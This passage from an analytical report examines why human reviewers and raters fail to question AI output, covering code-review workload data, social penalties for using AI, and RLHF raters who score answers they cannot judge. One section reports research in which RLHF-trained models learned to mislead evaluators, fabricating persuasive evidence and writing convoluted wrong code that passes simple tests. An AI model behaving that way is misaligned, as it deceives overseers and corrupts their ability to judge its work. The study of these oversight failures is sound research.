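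For an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, one of whom later withdrew. They earned $10 and had a chance of being invited back at double the rate, depending partly on scores from a human resources specialist. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the AI-assisted task. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

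The other experiment removed the career incentive. Almog recruited 220 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paid each a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. All of them had to join a one- to two-minute video call to learn whether they had earned the bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. The caller's opinion of them could not affect their pay.

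| | Upwork | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 449 | 220 |
| Who would see their reliance on AI | Specialist who influenced rehiring | Researcher on a short call |
| Answers switched to the AI's, reliance private | 30.5% | 44.0% |
| Answers switched to the AI's, reliance visible | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Final accuracy, reliance private | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Final accuracy, reliance visible | 76.4% | 78.2% |

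In both experiments, people followed the AI less when someone would see that they had, and made more mistakes as a result. They were no better at judging when to follow it. The Upwork workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. When Almog simulated undoing a random 14% of the switches to the AI's answer made by workers whose reliance was private, their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose reliance was visible. In the Prolific experiment, Almog estimates that people rejected recommendations that were right 85% of the time in favour of their own answers, which were right about a quarter of the time.

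An organisation that publishes each reviewer's acceptance rate for AI outputs to discourage rubber-stamping might therefore get more rejections without more scrutiny. But the AI was more accurate than any of the Upwork workers alone, so rejecting its advice was usually a mistake. If people were accepting too much from a less accurate system, the same reluctance to accept might improve their results. The workers also could not ask why the AI had chosen "oven". These experiments are direct evidence that social concern causes unjustified rejection of AI outputs, but they do not show whether it stops people from questioning them.

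The workers had some reason to worry. Almog asked 93 of those he rehired, all of whom had worked with their reliance visible, to score 20 other workers. A higher score made the scorer more likely to be paired with that worker, and scorers earned more if their partner did well at the AI-assisted task. On average, they added one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 for each extra percentage point of reliance. Three additional switches to the AI therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

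In Almog's model of the decision, a worker who faces no such penalty should switch whenever she thinks her own answer is less than 85% likely to be right. If the penalty for each switch is equivalent to losing 0.36 of a correct answer, that threshold falls to 49%. She would then keep an answer that she thought had a 60% chance of being right and turn down one with an 85% chance.

An evaluator might reasonably guess that, of two people with equal final accuracy, the one who switched less often is better without the AI. But the evaluators knew that everyone would have the AI's help again in the second job. The evaluators who imposed the penalty were also fellow workers, and experienced managers might score people differently.

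To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality to emphasise in the public feedback on their profile. When the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% otherwise. The instructions mentioned that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which may have strengthened the worry, but did not specify which quality employers would doubt. An overseer who wants to look confident in her own judgement can still reject an output, but she would look less confident if she said "I don't understand this".

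Half of the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible were also told that the specialist had been assured of every candidate's strong record. Almog expected this to reduce the effect, but it made no detectable difference. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations and that they had tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less. If the same is true of asking questions, a good reputation may not make a senior reviewer more willing to ask them.

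In an exploratory analysis of Almog's Prolific study, the effect was concentrated among participants from ethnic minorities, and white participants showed no response. The larger Upwork study found no evidence of a difference by ethnicity, so the earlier pattern may have been due to chance.

### Regret about using AI and about asking a person

A new employee often learns whether to consult a colleague or an AI tool by watching what others do. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine starting work at a consulting firm and being unsure how to prepare a market analysis. Participants read that their colleagues, or their superior, usually consulted a senior analyst or usually used an AI tool. They then read which of these two options they themselves had chosen, and that the client was disappointed with the result.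 Finally, they rated their regret on a five-point scale.

| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participant used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Participant asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

These are averages across the versions with colleagues and with a superior, which did not differ significantly. After adjusting for age, sex and education, using AI raised regret by 0.89 points and going against the norm raised it by 0.25. But almost all of the norm's effect was on people who had used AI. Those who asked the analyst regretted it about equally whether or not everyone around them was using AI.

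In a workplace where everyone relies on an AI tool, a person who goes to a human expert may not feel much worse if things go wrong, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants overseers to consult each other. Part of the reason may be that an expert can share the blame. Blaming the expert was a recurring theme in the written answers of participants who had asked the analyst when others used AI. But participants who had used the AI were more likely to mention not wanting to bother experts, which is a social reason not to ask.

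Kornowicz and colleagues measured how people imagine they would feel after a failure. Every version of the story in their experiment ended badly, and participants did not choose between the analyst and the AI. The feelings they imagined might influence such choices, but the experiment did not test this. It therefore does not fully support the conclusion that the wish to avoid regret is a central reason why people imitate others in their decisions about AI.

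### When a question exposes a colleague

A reviewer's question can also embarrass the person who submitted the work. Suppose she asks a colleague why his market report leaves out March sales, and he answers that the AI did that and he isn't sure why. Everyone present now knows that he used AI and submitted a report he could not explain. People do produce work they cannot explain, as one developer in Qiao and colleagues' study did.

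Other research also suggests that people may think less of colleagues who use AI. Almog describes a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians read about peers who relied on generative AI and judged their clinical skills to be weaker. In experiments, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI face penalties at work. Consulting a person seems to harm one's reputation less. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research in which patients trusted doctors who used computer-aided diagnosis less than doctors who consulted a colleague or decided alone.

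People respond to such penalties by hiding their use of AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) found that people under-report it even in a university survey, where little is at stake. If someone hides their use of AI in a report, the reviewer may assume that a person thought through every sentence. When a passage makes no sense to her, she is then more likely to blame her own lack of knowledge and less likely to suspect that nobody has understood it.

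A considerate reviewer who suspects that her colleague doesn't understand the AI's report either has a reason to stay quiet, particularly if he will soon review her work. A less considerate one might ask about it to embarrass him. A reviewer could also ask a question that reveals less about both of them, such as whether he has checked the March figures. He can then say yes, or have the AI write a reply, without either of them admitting that they don't understand the report.

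Researchers have studied the penalty for using AI, and people's tendency to hide that they use it, with real or described AI use. Those results suggest, but do not directly show, that reviewers hold back questions to protect a colleague. It is also an inference, though a very likely one, that people lose more respect for submitting work they do not understand than for using AI. If reviewers do hold back, the author may take a reviewer's approval as a sign that she understood the report, while she assumes that he understood it because he submitted it.

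## Workload, incentives and fear of consequences

A reviewer who doesn't mind looking ignorant may still approve an output she doesn't understand because she has forty more to check before Friday. Her employer decides how much she must review, what counts in her appraisal, whether she can reach someone who could answer her questions, and what happens to people who delay work.

Software companies keep the best records of how people behave under these conditions. Developers usually submit changes for review as pull requests, which are sets of edits with a short description. The hosting software stores every comment and approval. Researchers can count these across thousands of projects, but the records don't show when a reviewer didn't understand a change and didn't say so.

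### Confusion in code that people wrote

Code changes confused reviewers long before AI wrote any of the code. One reviewer working on Android, Google's phone operating system, gave a change a score of +2, which approves it, and added, "Though I don't really understand why ValueObject moved to runtime..." *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews*, by Ebert, Castor and colleagues, uses the comment as an example of confusion. The reviewer disclosed the confusion but still approved the change, so its author could add it to the codebase without replying.

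Code reviews slow software projects down, and *Confusion in Code Reviews* (Ebert and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the delay to reviewers who do not understand the change. In a longer study, Ebert and colleagues catalogued 30 reasons for confusion, 14 effects on the review and 13 ways of coping, and asked developers which reasons they met most often. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), the frequent reasons include a missing rationale, unfamiliar code, and discussion of non-functional requirements such as speed or security. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) adds long or complex changes and changes that address several issues at once.

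Confused reviewers asked for information, studied the existing code or talked to someone outside the review system. Only the requests for information left comments in the record, so comment counts understated how much reviewers questioned code, even when people wrote all of it.

AI seems likely to make most of these causes of confusion more common. An agent can produce a long code change in minutes, and the colleague who submits it may not know why the agent chose one design over another.

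Getting an answer also takes time and a willing colleague. A developer in *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) described very hard reviews as something "you know you can do", though they take a lot of time. The same study found that decisions were easier when people who could clear up the situation were available and did not keep leaving the team. Tension and conflict could follow when a team or company placed little value on reviews. The code under review was written by people, who could be expected to know what they had meant.

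### What developers check when they can't read everything

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 had more agent-written code than they could comfortably read. One who wanted only to change a font size spent a long time working out the code because an agent had written it. Another said that watching and criticising every step an agent took was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

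Many of them read something shorter instead. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan. One looked at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on tests. One developer said that bad test results are easier to spot than bad code, and another thought a team with perfect tests could treat the code as a "complete black box". Some skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. One gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

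These habits change both what people ask about and how much they ask. One developer would challenge the agent during planning with questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" A person who does that may have less to ask once the agent has written the code, so some of the questioning may have moved to a stage that review records don't cover.

But developers can't tell from a plan whether the agent departed from it, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, which is how the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got past the checks. Several of the interviewed developers said tests had to be good for this to work, but they couldn't tell from passing tests alone whether theirs were good enough.

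Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". That seems fair to the developers, but the study doesn't show whether the adaptations are safe. It relied on developers' own accounts of what they did, and nobody checked how many faulty changes got through. Most of these developers were also experienced and worked at well-funded companies, with generous AI usage limits and early access to new tools. People with less expertise probably have more trouble.

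### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged (added to the codebase) per engineer per month.

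The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
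| Share that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers thus approved most of the extra changes without comment, as one would expect if lack of time limited how many they could discuss. If they had stopped caring or become afraid to speak, the number of changes they discussed should have fallen. A silent approval can still follow a careful reading, and the records do not show how long anyone looked.

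Changes that received a written human comment took longer to merge. At the peak, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 114 hours from first edit to merging, while the equivalent peak for all merged changes was about 66 hours. In 2026 the figure for commented changes was still around 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge. Comments may not have caused all of the difference, because reviewers probably say more about difficult changes. The company's overall speed recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review. A reviewer with a question could see that asking it would put the change in the slower group.

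The target gave the reviewer little reason to question the code. It rewarded merged changes, which a question could only delay, and gave no credit for finding faults or being able to explain the code afterwards. He et al. suggest that companies set goals for how many changes people review, and how deeply, alongside goals for output.

There is only weak evidence that the target explains why reviewers commented so little. Excluding the effect of developers taking up AI, output rose by only about 10% after the target was announced. It rose by about another 12% when each developer started using the tools and kept growing as they used them more, so the increase came mostly from the tools. For review, He and colleagues report company-wide trends without estimating what caused them, so they cannot say whether reviewers would have commented more on the same volume of changes if there had been no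 target.

The code did not visibly get worse either. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, adjusting for how often they normally do each. Perhaps most of the questions that nobody asked would have revealed no problems. But these measures capture only problems that someone notices within days, and they miss slow damage such as code that nobody can safely change two years later.

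This was one company, and its conditions were unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on the tools. Extra reviewing is also common elsewhere. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

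### Do fewer comments mean fewer questions?

The broadest review data come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which proposes testing whether developers can explain AI-written work. It compares public code from 224 organisations in early 2024 with code from the nine months to June 2026. Between those periods, the typical regular contributor's submissions rose from about 6,000 lines a quarter to nearly 18,000.

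By June 2026, human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines than they had on all ordinary changes in early 2024. The rate had fallen to 36% of the earlier level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for changes without it. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of reduced attention.

Much of the drop depends on the choice of unit. Their monthly figures also give the average size of a reviewed change, and from that the number of comments on each one:

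| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change. The rest of the fall per line comes from changes getting bigger.

Whether bigger changes excuse the reviewers depends on what the changes contain. A change with twice as much new logic should raise more questions, and Ebert and colleagues found that long changes were a common source of confusion. If so, even a steady number of comments per change would mean that reviewers were asking too little. But Bodkin and colleagues count every line, including automatically generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers rarely comment on line by line. If AI has made changes longer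 by adding such material, or by writing ten lines where a person would write six, comments per line would fall even if reviewers were as curious as ever. The study does not separate these cases.

The comments also include corrections, suggestions and complaints about style. Neither Bodkin and colleagues nor He and colleagues separated out the comments that asked for an explanation. If AI makes fewer formatting mistakes, reviewers have less to correct, so the total number of comments could fall even if the number of requests for an explanation stayed the same.

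Automated reviewers could reduce human comments too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, these tools reviewed 84% of changes by the end. If a tool flags that a function fails on an empty list, no person needs to repeat it. Bodkin and colleagues exclude comments from known bots from their human counts, so work that moves from people to software looks like lost attention. Some attention is lost, though, because nobody learns from a bot's comment that the human reviewer failed to follow the code.

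Reviewers can also ask a model their questions. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues asks an agent to trace how data moves through a large pull request and diagram the result. These exchanges may never appear on the page where the team discusses the change. How often people do this is unknown. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study seldom did, so private questions may not make up for the missing public ones. However, those students were not reviewing a colleague's work.

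Comparing AI-written changes with other changes made at the same time also tests the inference. If people let AI's work pass because it comes from AI, its changes should attract less discussion. He et al. compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They were just as likely to get a human review.

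Bodkin and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with this. In June 2026, people had reviewed 71% of merged changes with detectable AI use and 79% of the rest. These percentages give the most weight to the projects with the most pull requests. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors instead makes both figures 78%. The gap therefore came from busy projects with relatively few regular contributors, and is weak evidence of how the typical contributor's project treats AI's work.

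These comparisons share a weakness in their non-AI groups. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried the AI label, so the unlabeled ones may have been unusual. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI in only 17% of changes and say the true share is higher. Some of their "non-AI" group is surely AI-written, which may be one reason the two groups look so similar.

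*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found instead that most AI-assisted changes closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were editing had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, but they waited longer than core members for approval of changes written without AI. Bodkin and colleagues chose prominent AI organisations, which may review more strictly than the average project. Both results can be right if review depends heavily on local habits.

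People do seem to leave one group of changes mostly unreviewed. Bodkin and colleagues set aside 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually a sign of automation. In early 2024 people reviewed about half of the changes from these accounts. By June 2026 they reviewed a fifth, and the accounts' share of all merged changes had grown from 4.7% to 15.2%. Only 3% to 7% of their changes received a comment on a specific line. Many may have been routine updates that needed no discussion, but the researchers did not classify them or establish whether AI wrote them.

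On balance, the review data show that people discuss a smaller share of the code than they used to, but not that confused reviewers have become less willing to ask about the changes they are reading. The growing volume of code explains most of the decline, since comments fell for AI-assisted and other changes alike, and reviewers at He and colleagues' company kept up their old rate of discussion as the number of changes awaiting review grew.

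### When nobody knows the answer

Reviewers usually take questions about human-written code to its author, but the author of an AI-assisted change may know little more about it than the reviewer does. Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reported that communication changed most when submissions came without context, when nobody seemed accountable for them, or when the submitter just repeated what a tool had produced. A reviewer who asks such a submitter why a function exists may get an answer from the same tool, which she could have got herself and still can't tell is true.

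Someone who knows the surrounding code might do better, but that is often not the person making the AI-assisted change. In *On Autopilot?*, 67.5% of AI-assisted changes came from contributors who did not own the code. An owner may be able to explain what the old code was for, but only the person who directed the AI can say what the new code was supposed to achieve, and even that person may not know how it works.

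Something similar may be happening inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written. He said people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only three people, and those who are uneasy about a change may be the most likely to write about it. They also work at companies where colleagues should be unusually able to explain what a model has done.

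Even when an expert exists, answering questions takes up her time, and the benefit often goes to another team. An organisation that wants people to ask has to make answering someone's job and set aside hours for it. Otherwise each new question adds to the expert's backlog, and colleagues who can see how busy she is will hesitate to send her more.

### Fear and futility

People also keep quiet because of what they expect to happen if they speak up. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson treated psychological safety as a belief shared by a whole team. Teams with more of it did more to learn as a group, including seeking feedback and talking about errors. The study measured existing teams, so it does not prove that making a team safer would lead its members to ask more questions.

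A year later, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described the opposite condition, organisational silence, in which employees widely withhold concerns about problems at work. They argued that it grows out of two shared beliefs, that speaking up is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. Their paper was theoretical, but the distinction is useful because an employee can hold either belief without the other. A junior reviewer may be sure that her question would expose a fault, and also sure that her manager would resent the delay. A senior reviewer may fear nobody but have stopped asking because asking never changes anything.

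A simple inequality shows why the difference matters. Suppose a reviewer asks only if

p · b > t + f

where p is the chance that her question changes anything, b is what that change is worth to her, t is the time it costs her and f is the penalty she expects, all counted in minutes of her time. Say a useful question saves her 60 minutes of trouble later and takes 10 minutes to ask. With no penalty, she should ask whenever p is above one in six. If she expects her manager's displeasure to cost her the equivalent of 20 minutes, p has to be above one in two. And if the trouble would land on another team, so that b is only 10 minutes, she has no selfish reason to ask at all, however likely she is to be right.

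Overseers who fear consequences expect to be harmed by questioning an output, while those who think questioning is futile see almost no chance that it will change anything. Heavy workloads make it harder to spare the time to ask, and a target that counts only output leaves overseers little to gain from asking. People often ask for reasons other than self-interest, such as pride in the work or concern for whoever will use it, so an account based only on personal gain and loss makes them look worse than they are.

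The code-review studies are informative about time, somewhat informative about rewards, and nearly uninformative about fear, because a frightened reviewer and a busy one leave the same wordless approval. Some company policies give reason to suspect that fear plays a part. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not take up AI tools. A reviewer at a company like that could reasonably worry that holding up AI-written work would look like resistance to AI. But her manager might also be grateful, and no study here measures which is more common.

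Reviewers who expect to be blamed for failures have a reason to keep their doubts out of the record. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she could not understand or control goes wrong. If a reviewer in that position writes "I didn't follow this part" and then approves the change, anyone investigating a failure can quote her, so a silent approval is easier to defend. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Accountability might therefore make a reviewer check more carefully but less willing to admit doubts.

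Surveys give some idea of how much AI output employees in other kinds of work accept without question. The largest is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the University of Melbourne ran with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of it. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own.

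KPMG has a commercial interest in companies worrying about how their staff use AI, though a university led the research. The answers are also self-reported, and someone who once failed to check an email counts the same as someone who never checks anything. More importantly, relying on an output without evaluating it is different from noticing a problem and keeping quiet, so these percentages don't measure how many employees recognised an AI error and did not report it, or how many of those feared retaliation.

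A manager who assumes that reviewers don't ask questions because they are afraid will probably promise that nobody will suffer for asking. The promise may help a junior reviewer who dreads her manager's reaction, if she believes it. It won't help a colleague whose last three questions were answered with text pasted from a chatbot and who still has forty changes to approve by Friday.

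## Raters who must score answers they cannot judge

A rater who does not understand an answer usually cannot send it back to its author or ask a colleague about it. She fills in a form, and its designer decided whether she can respond "I can't judge this." If she can't, she has to score the answer anyway.

### How a click becomes a training signal

Developers call training on raters' choices reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on a reward model, the second model that learns to predict those choices, which gives every answer a score. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers answer A:

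P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is about 2.2. If half the raters can't follow either answer and choose at random, A's share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons for choosing, so a random choice counts as much as an expert's judgment.

Raters who cannot follow an answer's content can still judge the writing, and they may take fluency as a sign of quality. This can bias their scores, whereas random guesses would favour neither answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

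### When the better-written answer is wrong

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about heart medication, and the wrong one is better written. Raters who follow the answers choose the correct one 90% of the time, and those who don't choose it 30% of the time. If a share s of the ratings comes from people who can't follow the answers, the share that favours the correct one is:

0.9(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.9 − 0.6s

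The correct answer loses its majority once s passes two thirds.

| Ratings from people who can't follow the answers | Ratings that favour the correct answer | Score gap in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.2 |
| One third | 70% | 0.85 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 42% | −0.32 |
| All | 30% | −0.85 |

If a developer sends cardiology questions to whoever is free, the share of raters who can't follow the answers could easily reach 80%. Collecting more ratings would then make the majority less likely to be right. A majority of three independent raters picks the correct answer 38% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so only about 5% of the time. If the raters who couldn't follow tossed coins instead, the correct answer would keep its majority as long as anyone understood it, and a larger panel would help.

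When raters abstain, the result changes even if none of them learns any cardiology. In the earlier 80% case, if half the people who can't follow the answers decline to rate, the vote is tied. If three quarters of them decline, the correct answer gets 60% of the remaining ratings.

The example is deliberately unfavourable, because the wrong answer is better written. Often the correct answer is also the better written one, and then raters who judge by the writing do no harm. But a chatbot in training can raise its score by improving either its writing or its accuracy, and on difficult questions the writing may be much easier to improve.

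### Wrong labels that routine checks miss

To measure the damage wrong ratings do, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some pairs in a public set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. With random swaps, the average gap between the two answers' scores halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. Raters who guess between two answers are wrong half the time, so those levels correspond to guessing on roughly a third and two thirds of the pairs.

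A developer might not notice swapped labels. The usual check is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model prefers the answer that people preferred. With 10% of the labels swapped, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random ones. The damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, and they tracked answer length more closely than the undamaged model's scores did.

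Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps in reward model scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Wu used these scores to define close pairs, but raters may not find the same pairs difficult. If they do, a rater who guesses only when she can't tell which answer is better does more damage than one who is occasionally careless.

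Wu's experiment with people suggests that asking raters for their reasons would not be a good way to catch the guesses. Fifty participants each chose the better of two AI answers and then wrote a justification on the next page. On four occasions, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and their reasons were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

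Nine people reported no switches during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and not said so, or the questionnaire may have made them think of it. The experiment did not test whether participants understood the answers, so it doesn't measure how often raters guess. But it does show that a plausible written reason is poor evidence that a rater chose carefully.

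### Models that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues studied the effects of training a model on judgements of this kind. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each, which was small for the time. One answered questions about stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs. They compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions.

For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers and could see both the model's argument and the full passage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in that time. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

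The researchers trained the story model in two ways, one using a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and the other using a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after evaluators in a pilot mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

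| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved the output (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people judged correct, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people judged correct, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct, and the evaluators had not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

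The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. In the story task, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself within an argument.

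The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from admitting doubt. When judging programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. They earned $1 and $2 respectively for a wrong verdict, and always $2 for choosing "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would make $5 on average by claiming 100% confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by honestly answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed the scheme this way to get verdicts, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as real probabilities.

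Evaluators still chose "unsure" when they found an argument weak. In a further test, the researchers trained the story model only on whether its answer was correct, and its generally unconvincing arguments led evaluators to choose "unsure". If that is typical, training a model to persuade removes one of the cues that make people abstain.

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary training. They found in the code that neither reward model for the story task was given the story, so nothing rewarded the model being trained for answering correctly. That model was given only the story's opening, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly.

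Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy was barely above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tried only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short.

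Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

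Chandna and colleagues are right that the experiment is weak evidence about developers who give their reward models the necessary information. But a reward model that was never given the story is a reasonable stand-in for raters who can't judge what they are scoring. On that reading, the original runs show what a model learns from a judge that can't check its answers, and comparing them with the corrected run shows how much more it learns when the judge can. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected run also used a newer model, and nobody has measured how convincing people would find that model's mistakes.

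### A rule against skipping

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that instructions had changed for the contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old guidelines told anyone without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip the task. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

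According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, contractors could still skip a task only if the prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. A question about a rare disease met neither condition. One contractor objected that they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

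Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other matters. Its spokesperson, Shira McNamara, said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure how well its systems work (Android Authority, *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024). Google also told Engadget that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

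That is a fair defence if the form records style and accuracy separately. A person who knows no cardiology can tell that an answer ignores half the question or has a broken table, and Google lost that information under the old rule. But if the form asks for one overall score, that person's opinion of the table goes into the same number as a cardiologist's opinion of the dose. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority reports which kind of form Google used.

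The same problem arises when a company uses ratings to evaluate a model rather than train it. If the raters can't follow the answers, a company comparing two versions may release the more polished one even when the other is more accurate.

### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

A right to skip is of limited use to raters who lose money when they stop to think. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert describes a project for a leading AI company on which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A rater on such a project may not be paid for the time she spends looking up an unfamiliar term.

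Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, drawing on 2025 Guardian reporting, describes tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines for Google's raters. One GlobalLogic rater said they had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems American data workers face. These conditions may affect many people, since Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, by one estimate in The Nation (2025).

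Secrecy makes it harder for raters to get outside help. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) writes that data workers often have to sign agreements that bar them from discussing tasks outside the platform, and that they commonly don't know who the client is. A rater scoring an answer about heart disease may not be allowed to show it to a sister who is a cardiologist.

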